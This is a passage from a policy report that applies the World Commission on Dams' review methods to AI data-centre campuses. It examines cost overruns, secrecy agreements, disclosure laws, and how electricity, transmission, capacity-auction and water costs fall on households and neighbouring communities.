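Adjusting for inflation reduces the average cost overrun from 56% to 21%, which is still large enough to spoil the economics of many projects. Delays were common, but not only among dams. Hydropower projects financed by the World Bank ran 28% late on average, and its thermal power plants ran 30% late. But the Bank's hydropower dams went 27% over budget, compared with 6% for thermal plants and 11% for more than 2,000 development projects of all kinds. Without these comparisons, a reader couldn't tell whether dams had a special problem or were typical big projects.

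Performance against target also changed with age. On average, irrigation dams watered about 70% of the planned area in their fifth year and about 100% by their thirtieth. Only 13 dams in the survey had data for year 30, so part of the improvement may come from comparing different sets of dams. Hydropower plants produced on average about 80% of their target in the first year and close to 100% in years two to five, though half or more still fell short in that period. The average stayed high because a few plants far exceeded their targets, some of which had installed more turbines than planned.

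Pak Mun shows how a dam can meet its target and still fail. The plant has the planned capacity and generated the planned amount of electricity over the year. But its main purpose was to supply power for four hours a day at peak demand, and in the dry season it could supply much less than planned. The planners assumed that the dam would replace a 150-megawatt gas turbine, but the case study found that it could replace only a 21-megawatt one. Together with a 68% cost overrun, this cut the project's estimated rate of return from 12.1% a year to 7.9%, less than the money could have earned elsewhere in Thailand.

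### How representative the sample was

Critics in the dam industry objected that the Commission's sample was too small and did not represent the world's dams. The Commission surveyed fewer than 3 in every 1,000 large dams. Including the dams it looked at in other ways, it covered about 1,000 of 45,000.

How the Commission chose its sample matters more than the sample's size. The survey combined the case-study dams, others in the same river basins, dams from existing databases and a random selection, which makes any error hard to calculate. If the 81 dams with cost data had all been chosen at random, the estimate that about three-quarters of large dams went over budget would be accurate to within about 9 percentage points, whether the world had 45,000 dams or 450,000. China had nearly half of the world's large dams but none of the eight case studies. The case studies also included some very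 large projects, with three of the complexes costing over $6 billion each.

The best reply to the critics is that other people's samples also show average overruns. The African Development Bank found an average of 2% on ten projects, the Asian Development Bank's records showed 16% on 23, and the Inter-American Development Bank's showed 45%. A list from the campaign group International Rivers Network showed 242% on 14 dams, most of them in India. All the samples together cover 248 dams, with an average overrun of just over 50%, or 40% without the campaigners' list and the Indian dams in the survey. It seems safe to conclude that large dams usually cost more than planned, but anyone quoting a single percentage should say which dams it covers.

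The commissioners wrote that their data should not be seen as the "final verdict" on large dams. They were more worried about missing baseline data than about the number of dams. Few owners had recorded the state of a valley's fisheries, farms and incomes before construction, so nobody could later say with confidence how much the dam had changed them. China's count of displaced people is as uncertain as India's. In the late 1980s China officially recognised 10.2 million people as resettled for reservoirs, but dams on the Yangtze and its tributaries alone had moved at least 10 million.

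### The distribution table

A dam can meet all its targets and still leave one group of people much worse off. To check for this, a reviewer needs a distribution table, with one row for each affected group and columns for what that group gains, loses and risks. The Commission's chapter on people contains some of the material for one, with the benefits of the case-study dams in one table and the groups they harmed in another. The Commission's Guideline 9 calls for the same kind of analysis before a new project goes ahead, so that officials know who will gain and who will lose while they can still change the plan.

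Irrigation shows why the groups need separate rows. The World Bank expected farmers at Aslantas to repay only about a quarter of the cost of building and running the scheme. By 1998, inflation had reduced the authorities' 1986 charge to about three US cents per hectare. In India, irrigation charges covered only about 10% of running costs by the end of the 1980s, and by the mid-1990s the annual loss was over $1 billion. A single total for the project would not show that farmers with irrigated land gained at taxpayers' expense.

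The Commission called this single-total method a "balance-sheet" approach and rejected it where costs and benefits are very unequally shared. One problem is that the total is the same whether the people who lose get full compensation or none, and compensation is usually what the dispute is about. Suppose that the example campus earns its owner $200 million a year and costs each of the 10,000 people in its county $1,000 a year in higher bills, noise and lost water. The losses come to $10 million, so the net gain is $190 million. If the owner pays every resident $1,000 a year, the net gain is still $190 million, because a payment from one group to another cancels out.

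Economists' defence of the single total is reasonable, but it assumes that somebody compensates the losers or that the losses fall on different people each time. If a project makes $190 million more than it costs, the winners can afford to pay compensation, and governments can do this through taxes and spending. If a government approves many such projects, most people should come out ahead over time. The Commission's evidence is against both assumptions, since displaced people often got little or nothing, and the losers were disproportionately poor or indigenous.

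A distribution table alone isn't enough to decide whether a project should go ahead. Nearly every project makes somebody worse off, so if one bad row were enough to stop a project, nobody could build a railway. It is sensible to use both the total and the table. If the total is negative, the winners can't compensate the losers even in principle, and the project should usually stop. If the total is positive, the table shows whom the developer has to negotiate with and roughly how much it would take to compensate them.

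The table for the example campus starts out empty:

| Group | Gains | Pays | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the campus and its investors | | | |
| AI companies that use the computers, and their customers | | | |
| Electric utility and its shareholders | | | |
| Households on the same grid | | | |
| Other businesses on the same grid | | | |
| Farms and towns that share the water supply | | | |
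| Indigenous peoples with rights to the land or water | | | |
| People living within earshot or downwind | | | |
| Construction workers (1,500 at peak) | | | |
| Permanent staff (150) | | | |
| County government and schools | | | |
| State taxpayers | | | |

Two rules would make the table harder to manipulate. Any payment from one group to another has to appear in both rows, so if households pay the utility an extra $5 million, the utility's row must show $5 million coming in. A reviewer who has no figure should write "unknown", because a blank cell or a zero is easy to read as no cost. Some rows will also need to be split, since a household that owns land next to the campus may sell it at a good price, while a neighbour who rents bears the noise and has no land to sell.

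### Choosing AI projects to study

A review of AI campuses could use the Commission's design with a few changes. For the eight case studies, the members who represent cost-bearers could choose three campuses, the company and utility members another three, and the chair two more to fill the gaps. Each side would probably pick campuses that support its position, but that is fine as long as everybody can see who picked which. The eight should include sites with and without their own generators, in wet and dry places, and under different utilities.

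The survey could be much better than the Commission's, because there are far fewer large AI campuses than large dams. A review could try to cover every operating campus above 100 megawatts on the grid or in the country it studies, so that nobody could dispute how the sample was chosen. It should also cover projects that failed. According to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers*, local campaigns got 20 proposed American projects, worth over $41 billion, cancelled in the first three months of 2026. A county that nearly got a campus is about the best comparison for one that did. If electricity bills rose equally in both, the campus is probably not the main cause, unless the two counties share a utility.

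This comparison partly makes up for missing baseline data at existing sites. At new sites, reviewers should start measuring when the developer applies for a permit, because the fastest campuses open little more than a year after construction begins. A year of data on groundwater levels, night-time noise, air quality and household bills would cost very little compared with a campus and would be impossible to collect afterwards.

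Reviewers should also compare campuses of the same age. The World Bank expected its irrigation projects to earn 17.7% a year when it approved them, but its estimate fell to 14.8% at completion and 9.3% six to eight years later. Most big AI campuses are too new for that later check, so a review in 2027 would judge them at the stage when projects tend to look good. Power and water are the exception, because first-year use may be low while the owner is still installing computers. Reviewers should also compare each stage of a campus with the promise made for that stage. Otherwise, a site that doubles in size will seem to have used more water and created more jobs than promised.

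### Which promises to check

The Commission's rule requires a written promise, which is harder to find for a private project. The World Bank wrote an appraisal of each dam it paid for, with figures for costs and output. A company has no duty to publish an equivalent. Its promises are scattered among tax-break applications, permit requests, council presentations and press releases, and they may not match. The fairest figure to use is the last one officials were given before they voted.

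| Promise | What to measure | Who else has the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | People at work on the site each year, with builders, permanent staff and contractors counted separately | State employment records |
| Tax revenue | Tax paid each year, minus tax breaks and public spending on the project | County and state tax offices |
| Power | Total use, highest draw, and draw during the grid's busiest hours | Electric utility |
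| Water | Volume taken, volume not returned, and use on the highest day | Water utility |

Peak figures are included because a yearly total can hide the problem, as it did at Pak Mun. A campus might use a modest amount of water over the year but take most of it in a few hot weeks, when farms and towns need it too. For this reason, the Water Foundation asks companies to report projected and actual use, consumption and peak demand. Similarly, the example campus could truthfully report using 3.5 terawatt-hours of electricity a year whether or not it cut its use during a heatwave, but the strain on the grid would be very different.

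The third column matters most when a company refuses to cooperate. Municipal systems supply 97% of the water that American data centres use, according to the Water Foundation. In nearly every case, then, a public body or its contractor already reads the meter, though it may not be allowed to share the reading.

### Non-disclosure agreements

Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid them to tell the public about a proposed project. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* cites a count by Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby, who found such agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre. In Wisconsin, these agreements kept four of seven major projects secret, and some officials knew of a project more than a year before the public did, according to Wisconsin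 Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026).

There are legitimate reasons for some secrecy. If a landowner learns that a trillion-dollar company needs the field, the price goes up, and a rival may want the same substation. Companies also share financial details when they ask for public loans. North Dakota's governor, Kelly Armstrong, raised this problem in September 2026 over a bill on industrial projects, News From The States reported. The first draft would have let the state-owned Bank of North Dakota sign a confidentiality agreement with a farm but not with an ethanol plant. An amendment would allow agreements covering information that state law already treats as confidential.

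But these reasons justify much less secrecy than developers get. The land price stops mattering once the company has bought the land or an option on it, and a cooling system's expected water use is hardly a trade secret if the town has to supply the water. A better rule is to let secrecy expire, as Pima County, Arizona, does. According to the AI Now Institute, all the county's secrecy agreements end 90 days before any public vote, and the county must then disclose the details.

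Ninety days is probably too short for a small town with no expertise. *Data Centers, Water, and Energy* (Harrington, Coleman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the administrator of Byron, Minnesota, asked the University of Minnesota what a town would give up in water and energy, after a power company had presented the benefits of data centres to local officials. Answering him took a year-long project with three cities, and the researchers note that there is still little research on data centres. A standing review could do this work once and give the results to every town, and 90 days might then be enough.

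### Disclosure laws

State legislators in the United States have tried to go further, with little success. More than a dozen states had bills to stop state or local governments from signing these agreements for large data centres, but only Delaware's had passed the legislature by late August 2026, according to Miller (2026) in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*. The bills had sponsors from both parties, and most of the opposition came from business groups. In Minnesota, one House committee passed a ban without opposition, but nine Republicans on another voted it down after the state's Chamber of Commerce testified, according to the Minnesota Women's Press' *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving*.

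Delaware's House passed the bill by 37 votes to 3 on 24 June, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). It covers data centres that use, or could use, 100 megawatts or more. The reason given in the official synopsis, the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026), is that secrecy deprives communities of the chance to understand and respond to issues that directly affect them. The local broadcaster WBOC reported that any agreement that breaks the rule would be "void and unenforceable". A Utah bill, the Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026), would also have made governments publish any forbidden agreement they had signed. This addition is useful because officials who don't know that an agreement is void may still be afraid to break it.

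The Delaware bill is too new to have produced any results. It stops officials from promising silence, but reviewers would still lack information they need because it does not require the company to report anything, before or after the campus opens. The European Union, by contrast, already requires data centres to report on their energy performance under its Energy Efficiency Directive. On 21 September 2026 the European Commission also put forward a common rating scheme, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The scheme covers energy and water use, waste heat, clean power generated on site, and the ability to cut electricity use when the grid is short of power.

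The EU labelling scheme would apply to any data centre with more than 500 kilowatts of computing capacity. Delaware's threshold is 200 times higher. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the rules, and the first labels for individual sites should appear in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Nobody can yet say whether the labels will change what companies build. The European Commission is also consulting until 14 December on minimum performance standards, which it plans to propose in the second quarter of 2027.

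The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects to the ratings in Peters (2026), *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*. Cooling is harder in Seville than in Stockholm, but the European Commission intends the ratings to help people compare data centres in the same region, which answers part of the complaint. A more serious limit for this kind of review is that the ratings cover resources and not people. A campus could earn an excellent label while households pay for its power line and the jobs promised to the county never arrive.

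### Getting the remaining figures

A review with legal powers could order companies and utilities to hand over documents, and a private contract usually can't block a lawful order. A review without such powers can still gather much of the evidence. Satellite images and permits, which Epoch AI already uses, give a fair estimate of a campus's size and cooling equipment. Tax offices and water utilities hold much of the rest, and in many places a public records request will obtain it if no secrecy agreement prevents its release.

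For figures that really are sensitive, two reviewers, one nominated by the companies and one by the cost-bearers, could read the originals and jointly certify a range for publication, such as "between 80% and 90% of the promised jobs". This adapts the Commission's practice of having outsiders check an owner's data. The range has to be fairly wide because, if the promise is public, readers could work out the exact figure from an exact percentage.

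Companies also need a reason to cooperate. The simplest is a default estimate. If a company withholds a number, the reviewers publish the highest value its equipment allows, labeled as an upper limit. If the owner of the example campus refused to disclose its electricity use, the reviewers would assume that it ran at full load all year and publish 4.4 terawatt-hours (500 megawatts × 8,760 hours), a quarter more than the true 3.5. The owner could correct this at any time by showing the meter readings. Because the default would overstate the costs of secretive companies, reviewers should keep these estimates out of any average and state how many campuses the estimates cover.

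## Working out who pays for the electricity

Many of the people who might pay for an AI campus live far from it. A household 200 miles away on the same grid can pay through its electricity bill without the bill showing it. *Water, Noise, Power* (Lorica, 2026) reports that data centres used 4.7% of American electricity in 2024, and that the central projection from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, is 11.8% for 2030. Households on the same grid are probably the largest group in the distribution table and the one whose costs are hardest to estimate. To estimate those costs, a reviewer has to start with how a utility sets its prices.

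### From spending to bills

A private American utility usually has a monopoly on delivering electricity in its area, and a state commission sets its prices in a hearing called a rate case. The commission starts from the *rate base*, which is the cost of the power stations, lines and substations in service (the utility's *plant*) minus depreciation so far. It multiplies the rate base by a rate of return that it considers fair. Then it adds running costs such as fuel, maintenance and taxes, plus a yearly depreciation charge that pays back the cost of the plant. The total is what the utility may collect from its customers. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues (2026) describe the method in more detail in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. Google's charity, Google.org, supported their review.

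Suppose a utility spends $900 million on new plant, spreads the cost evenly over 30 years and earns 8% a year on whatever customers have not yet paid back. In the first year, customers pay $30 million in depreciation and $72 million in return. The return shrinks as they pay off the plant, but it totals about $1.1 billion over the 30 years, more than the plant cost. Utilities make most of their profit this way and generally make none on fuel. A utility therefore gains from any large customer that gives it a reason to build, whichever customers pay for the plant.

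The commission next divides the total among classes of customer, such as households, shops and factories. The guiding principle is *cost causation*, meaning that whoever causes a cost should pay it. Households usually pay the most per unit because they need many miles of local wires and each use little power, while a factory takes a lot of power from one high-voltage line.

The principle is hard to apply. Suppose existing customers use 14 terawatt-hours a year from old power stations at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. The example campus needs another 3.5 terawatt-hours a year, which only a new station can supply, at 9 cents. One expert could argue that all customers together cause the need for all the stations, so everybody should pay the average, 5.8 cents. Another could argue that the utility would not have built the new station without the campus, so the campus should pay 9 cents. The campus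 would pay $112 million a year more under the second method, and there is no accounting rule for choosing between the two.

The second expert's argument is stronger for AI campuses, though not for every new customer. When a town grows by a thousand houses, nobody charges the newcomers extra for the next power station. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) explains that ordinary growth comes from thousands of customers across the whole area, whereas a utility that expands for data centres knows which few companies it is building for, and those companies can afford to pay.

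### When a new customer lowers everyone else's bill

Most of the cost of a grid doesn't change with use. A power line costs the same whether it is half full or nearly full. If a campus moves into an area with spare capacity and pays the normal rate, the utility can spread its existing costs over more sales, and other customers' share falls.

Between 2019 and 2024, states where demand grew faster generally had smaller electricity price rises, and in some, prices fell after adjusting for inflation, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. Utilities in those years were mostly replacing old equipment, which they would have had to do even without the new demand. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), written with the consultancy Brattle, adds that large amounts of data centre demand did not appear to change the pattern.

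That finding has two limitations. Companies look for cheap power and spare capacity, so some of those states may have attracted data centres because their prices were already under control. Statewide figures can also hide local differences, and Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite studies of smaller areas that link clusters of data centres to higher local prices.

National prices don't show who pays either. The laboratory's July update, *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), covers prices up to 2025. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported from it that average rates rose 2.6% after inflation in 2025 and were only 3% above their 2019 level. Before inflation, household rates rose 33% from 2019 and industrial rates rose 27%. That gap might mean that costs are moving from large customers to small ones, but spending on local wires would produce the same gap, because households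 depend on them most. In Virginia and Texas, which both have many data centres, real prices fell before 2025 and rose that year.

Ryan Wiser, who works on these studies at the laboratory, gave a talk in December 2025 subtitled "It could go either way". *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, 2025) seems right about this. A campus lowers other customers' bills if it pays more than it adds to the utility's costs, and raises them if it pays less. Higher bills are becoming more likely because the new equipment that campuses need now costs more than the old equipment already on the grid.

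### Shared power lines

The cost of supplying a data centre reaches the most distant households through regional power lines. PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, approved $5 billion of new lines in December 2023, citing the closure of old power stations and "unprecedented data center load growth", mainly in Virginia. Martin and Peskoe trace what happened to the cost.

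PJM divided half of the $5 billion among its utilities by their share of regional demand. It divided the other half with a computer model that estimates how much each utility benefits. In total, PJM charged Virginia's utilities about half of the cost and Maryland's about 10%, or roughly $500 million. Maryland's commission applied its own formula, under which households pay on average 66% of such costs. Maryland households therefore owe about $330 million for lines that PJM planned partly because of data centres in another state. The commission never decided that households should pay for these lines, but applied a formula from a time when new lines served everybody.

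PJM argues that other customers still benefit from new lines, at least in part. A new line makes the whole grid more reliable and lets cheaper power reach more places, and some of the $5 billion would have been necessary without any data centres. But this argument doesn't hold for every line. In 2024, Virginia's largest utility applied to build a $23 million project for a single data centre. The state commission's staff said the project would probably not have been necessary otherwise, yet the existing formula put about half of the cost on households.

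Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, the state agency that represents utility customers, has taken the dispute to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission lines and wholesale electricity markets. The office estimates that Maryland customers will pay an extra $1.6 billion over ten years for lines that mostly serve data centres elsewhere, according to Energy Connects' *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says* (2026). Because this figure comes from one side in a legal complaint, a reviewer should ask PJM for its own estimate.

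A campus can also reduce its share by using less power in the few hours that determine how utilities divide these costs. This reduces the need for new infrastructure, but existing lines cost as much as before, so other customers pay what the campus avoids.

### Capacity prices

In PJM's region, many utilities buy power in a wholesale market. PJM also holds auctions for *capacity*, a power station's promise to be available in a future year, which it pays for separately from electricity. Every station that sells capacity gets the same price, and PJM uses a forecast of demand to decide how much to buy. A large new customer can therefore raise the price of all the capacity that other customers need.

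In the July 2026 auction, PJM bought about 138,000 megawatts at $325 per megawatt per day, a total of $16.4 billion for one year (PJM 2026). At that volume, each extra dollar on the price costs buyers about $50 million a year. The example campus would pay less than half a percent of that increase, and other customers would pay the rest. A contract between the campus and its own utility can't correct this, because most of the money comes from customers of other utilities.

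PJM's capacity prices have risen more than tenfold. The auction for the year starting in June 2024 cleared at $28.92, and the next four cleared at $269.92, $329.17, $333.44 and $325, according to a New Jersey state report, *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026). A temporary cap held the price down in the last three. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that the December 2025 auction alone would have cost $9.9 billion more without the cap, Utility Dive reported.

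The monitor has also estimated how much of the cost comes from data centres by comparing each auction's cost with what it would have been without their demand. Joseph Bowring, the firm's president, told Utility Dive that data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the July auction, or 38%, and $29.4 billion of the last four auctions, or 46%. Most of that is for demand that doesn't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, data centres added $6.5 billion, about $6.2 billion of it for ones that companies had not yet built.

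These are the best estimates available, but they are open to objections. PJM points out that many utilities own power stations or have long contracts, so their customers don't pay the auction price and the totals overstate what reaches bills. The method would also attribute higher prices to any other large block of demand. If the monitor removed every air conditioner from the forecast, for example, the price would fall too. Data centres differ because their demand is new. That is a reason to charge them, but it depends on the same judgement as the 9-cent power station.

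The third objection is that the auction is at fault. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the AI industry to customers who would rather the blame fell on PJM. But rising demand and a badly designed auction can both be responsible, because the auction's flaws make prices rise more for a given increase in demand, and electricity customers pay the full increase.

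Capacity is only part of the wholesale bill. According to *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026), total wholesale costs in PJM rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor had covered by August, and data centre demand made up 9% of that total. That 9% is about $5 billion, while the rise was about $18 billion, so even if all of the data centre cost were new this year, it would explain less than a third of the increase. Reports that quote data centres' 46% share of capacity costs should also quote their 9% share of total wholesale costs.

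High prices have so far brought customers little of the new generating capacity they are supposed to encourage. Only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity cleared in the July auction, and PJM ended about 6,800 megawatts short of its reserve target, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. With the price at the cap, further demand adds to the shortage instead of the price, which raises customers' risk of blackouts. Most of the extra money has gone to the owners of existing stations, and the distribution table for the example campus is missing a row for them.

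PJM plans to hold its next capacity auction on 9 December 2026. On 27 November, consumer advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio asked FERC to postpone it and to order a separate auction for data centres, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). PJM's board had already refused a delay, arguing that a late change would disrupt the market, that the price cap protects customers and that leaving out data centre demand could make the grid less reliable. PJM is introducing a stricter check on large customers' forecasts and usually finishes a new forecast in February, according to *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), a letter to PJM from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel. A December auction would therefore commit customers to paying for demand that the February forecast might remove.

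Ireland may have a similar problem. Data centres use more than 20% of its electricity. NRDC, an American environmental group, warns in *The Global AI Buildout Needs Energy Transition Guardrails* that data centre growth could raise capacity payments, which Irish customers fund through their bills. NRDC doesn't estimate how much of the cost so far is due to data centres.

### Discounted contracts

Some large customers negotiate a special contract with the utility instead of paying a standard rate. The commission usually has to approve the contract. If the contract price is below the cost of serving the customer, the utility can ask in its next rate case to recover the difference from its other customers.

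Martin and Peskoe read 40 state proceedings on such contracts for data centres. Commissions often approved the contracts in short orders with hardly any analysis. They routinely let utilities keep the terms secret, and few outsiders took part, since a contract affects other bills only indirectly. Mississippi has removed its regulators' power to review contracts between utilities and data centres. Kansas lets regulators approve a special rate to gain jobs and tax revenue, and has no rule against setting that rate below cost. A state may reasonably decide to subsidise an employer, but electricity bills are a poor way to raise the money, because they take a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones.

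The clearest evidence of a utility deliberately shifting costs to other customers comes from outside the AI industry. Duke Energy, a large utility, offered one of its bigger customers a $325 million discount to keep it from switching to a rival. Internal documents showed a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other customers by raising their rates. This became public only because the rival sued. One case can't show how common the practice is. Martin and Peskoe accept that a data centre could in theory pay too much under a secret contract, but they think it unlikely, since a company that can choose among utilities won't sign a bad deal. A review could check by having its two nominated readers, one from each side, compare the contract price with the cost the utility claimed in its last rate case.

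### Plant that nobody is left to pay for

In the remaining route, which is the simplest, a utility builds for a customer who then uses less than planned or leaves. Suppose a utility builds $900 million of new plant for the example campus and recovers the cost evenly over 30 years, or $30 million a year, ignoring interest. The owner installs computers more slowly than planned and takes only 60% of its contracted demand. If the owner is charged by use, it pays $18 million a year and other customers pay the remaining $12 million.

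A *minimum bill* reduces that. If the campus must pay for at least 85% of its contracted demand whether or not it uses the power, it pays $25.5 million and others pay $4.5 million.

If the campus closes after ten years, customers have paid back $300 million and $600 million remains. The utility can usually keep charging for infrastructure that the commission has approved, so the remaining customers pay the full $30 million a year for the next 20 years.

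| Situation | Campus pays a year | Others pay a year | Per household a year (500,000 households) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 60%, pays by use | $18 million | $12 million | $24 |
| Takes 60%, 85% minimum bill | $25.5 million | $4.5 million | $9 |
| Closes after ten years, no exit fee | Nothing | $30 million | $60 |

Each household pays $1,200 over those 20 years. In practice, shops and factories would pay part of it, and interest would make every figure in the table larger. With the 8% return used earlier, the $12 million would be about $41 million in the first year.

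An *exit fee* is a payment the customer owes if it leaves early. How much it helps depends on how the contract calculates it. A fee equal to the minimum bill for the years left on the contract may not cover the remaining cost of the plant, because contracts are much shorter than the plant's life.

| Exit fee if the campus closes after ten years | Fee | Left for others | Per household |
|---|---|---|---|
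| None | Nothing | $600 million | $1,200 |
| Minimum bill to the end of a 12-year contract | $51 million | $549 million | $1,098 |
| Minimum bill to the end of a 14-year contract | $102 million | $498 million | $996 |
| Whole unpaid cost | $600 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Only a fee linked to the unpaid cost of the plant protects households. A $600 million fee is only 4% of what the owner spent on computers. The utility could refund part of it if another customer takes over the connection, which is quite likely where power is scarce. The utility should also hold a guarantee from a bank or the parent company, because the company that signs the contract may be a subsidiary with no money of its own.

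These figures cover only the new plant. Suppose the campus also pays $20 million a year towards old lines that would have cost the same without it. At 60% use, other customers pay $12 million more for new plant and $20 million less for old lines, so they save $8 million overall, or $16 per household. A discounted contract could easily cancel that saving. A higher price in the capacity auction could too, since a one-dollar rise would cost the whole PJM region $50 million. That is only about 75 cents for each of the region's 67 million people, but six times the local gain. A campus can lower bills in its own utility's area and raise them across 13 states, and a reviewer who looks only at the local utility would record a benefit.

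### Large-load tariffs

A *large-load tariff* sets such protections publicly for every very large new customer, rather than leaving them to secret contracts. By July 2026, twenty-five American utilities had adopted or proposed one, according to Latitude Media, an energy news outlet.

AEP Ohio, a utility that serves Columbus and other areas, first proposed that data centres pay for 90% of their maximum demand for ten years. The version that Ohio's regulator approved in July 2025 covers new data centres above 25 megawatts. They must pay for at least 85% of the demand they sign up for. This lasts up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up. They must also show that they can afford the payments, and they are charged a fee if they leave early. In November 2025 Virginia's regulator approved a separate rate class, starting in January 2027, for Dominion Energy customers that need 25 megawatts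 or more. These customers sign 14-year contracts and pay for power lines based on at least 85% of their contracted demand, and for generation based on at least 60%.

That last number makes a big difference to the example. If the $900 million went on power lines, Dominion's 85% minimum would cut the cost to others from $12 million to $4.5 million. If it went on power stations, a campus taking 60% would already be paying the minimum, and others would still pay $12 million. A lower minimum for generation makes some sense, since a utility can sell spare power to other buyers more easily than it can move a substation, though it may not get a good price.

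A tariff also applies only within the utility's own area. When AEP Ohio made its proposal, neighbouring utilities objected that it would not protect them. If AEP builds regional lines for data centres that never open, PJM still divides half of the cost among utilities according to their shares of demand. AEP's share would not have grown, so its neighbours would help pay for those lines.

### Federal action

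FERC is the obvious body to close that gap. In June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to show that their rules for connecting large customers are fair, or to propose better ones. The orders cover customers above 50 megawatts on high-voltage lines, and deal with how they connect and how they pay for upgrades and use of the lines, according to the law firm White & Case. Preventing cost shifts is one of the five issues, and FERC later moved the deadline for answers to mid-November, Howland (2026) reported. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had suggested a national rule, but FERC chose the faster route of separate orders. Its chair, Laura Swett, said the changes would apply only in future and would not disturb deals already under negotiation, Latitude Media reported. Large campuses now in talks with utilities may therefore escape them.

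FERC has also reviewed an extra purchase of power supplies that PJM planned after missing its reserve target. Maryland's consumer advocate warned that the purchase could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). In September, Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* that FERC had approved only part of the plan because of concerns over who would pay, and that PJM had delayed the purchase.

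Congress has done less. According to Missoula Current, a House committee unanimously passed the Ratepayer Protection Act in July 2026. The act would require state regulators to consider making data centres pay for their own power and infrastructure, but regulators could still decide against it.

### Company pledges

In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. Nearly 200 companies, utilities and governors had joined by July. By late November more than 300 organisations had joined, including large utilities such as Dominion and AEP. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, the signatories cover about 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses.

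The companies promise to build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centres and pay its full cost. They also promise to pay for the lines and grid upgrades they need, and to negotiate separate rates that they will pay whether or not they use the power. The other two commitments are to support local jobs and to help the grid in emergencies, for instance by making their backup generators available.

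If every company kept these promises, most of the costs in the example would disappear. The promise of new supply is especially valuable because it addresses capacity prices, which a tariff between a campus and its utility cannot do. A campus that brings 500 megawatts of new, reliable supply adds about as much power to the market as it uses.

But the pledge has no audit, no duty to report and no penalty, and Inside Climate News described it in March as a set of nonbinding promises. It doesn't require the new supply to start before the data centre does, and a campus that opens two years before its power station raises prices for those two years. The text sets no minimum number of years for the separate rates and doesn't mention exit fees, so a company could keep its promise and still leave others to pay the $600 million. It also doesn't define which upgrades a data centre "requires", which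 is what the dispute over PJM's regional lines is about.

The White House responds to doubts about enforcement by pointing out that governors, utilities and developers have now signed, as well as the AI companies. But state utility commissions, which set the rates, are not among the signatories. A utility's signature also provides less assurance than it seems to, because the utility earns its return on new plant whichever customers pay for it.

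The pledge is still useful to a review because the World Commission on Dams used written public promises like it to judge dams. For each campus, reviewers could ask the owner and the utility for the cost of the plant built to serve it, how much the owner has paid and is committed to pay, and the opening dates of the campus and its new power supply. The utilities already have most of these figures, and many have signed the same pledge.

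## Working out who gives up water, land and clean air

A campus can pay its full share of grid costs and still leave its neighbours worse off, because it may use up the town's spare water, cover farmland and bring noise and exhaust to nearby homes. Most of this harm falls within a few miles of the site, so a reviewer can identify the people affected more easily than the households that pay through their electricity bills. Measuring their losses is harder, and for water even the basic units cause confusion.

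### How a campus uses water

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which the cooling system has to move outdoors. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes the usual system as three loops. Air or liquid carries heat away from the chips, a second loop takes it to a chiller, which is a large refrigerating machine, and a third carries it outside. The third loop usually uses most of the water. In a cooling tower, warm water falls through moving air and some of it evaporates, which cools the rest. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators also have to regularly drain and replace some of the water. A dry cooler blows air over sealed pipes, like a car radiator, and uses almost no water.

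Companies often call a campus "closed-loop", but the phrase may describe only the pipes that serve the chips, and the campus can still evaporate water outside. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt data centre takes at most 1.5 million litres, about as much as eight American homes use indoors in a year. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Indiana campus, whose owner advertises a closed loop, has secured 30 million litres of public water a day for hot weather.

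Water *withdrawn* is everything a campus takes from a river, an aquifer or the town's mains. Water *consumed* is the part that doesn't return as wastewater, mostly because it evaporates. Han and colleagues estimate that American data centres consume about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with 12% for other customers of public water systems. A town's treatment works has to supply everything the campus withdraws, while a farmer downstream loses only what the campus consumes.

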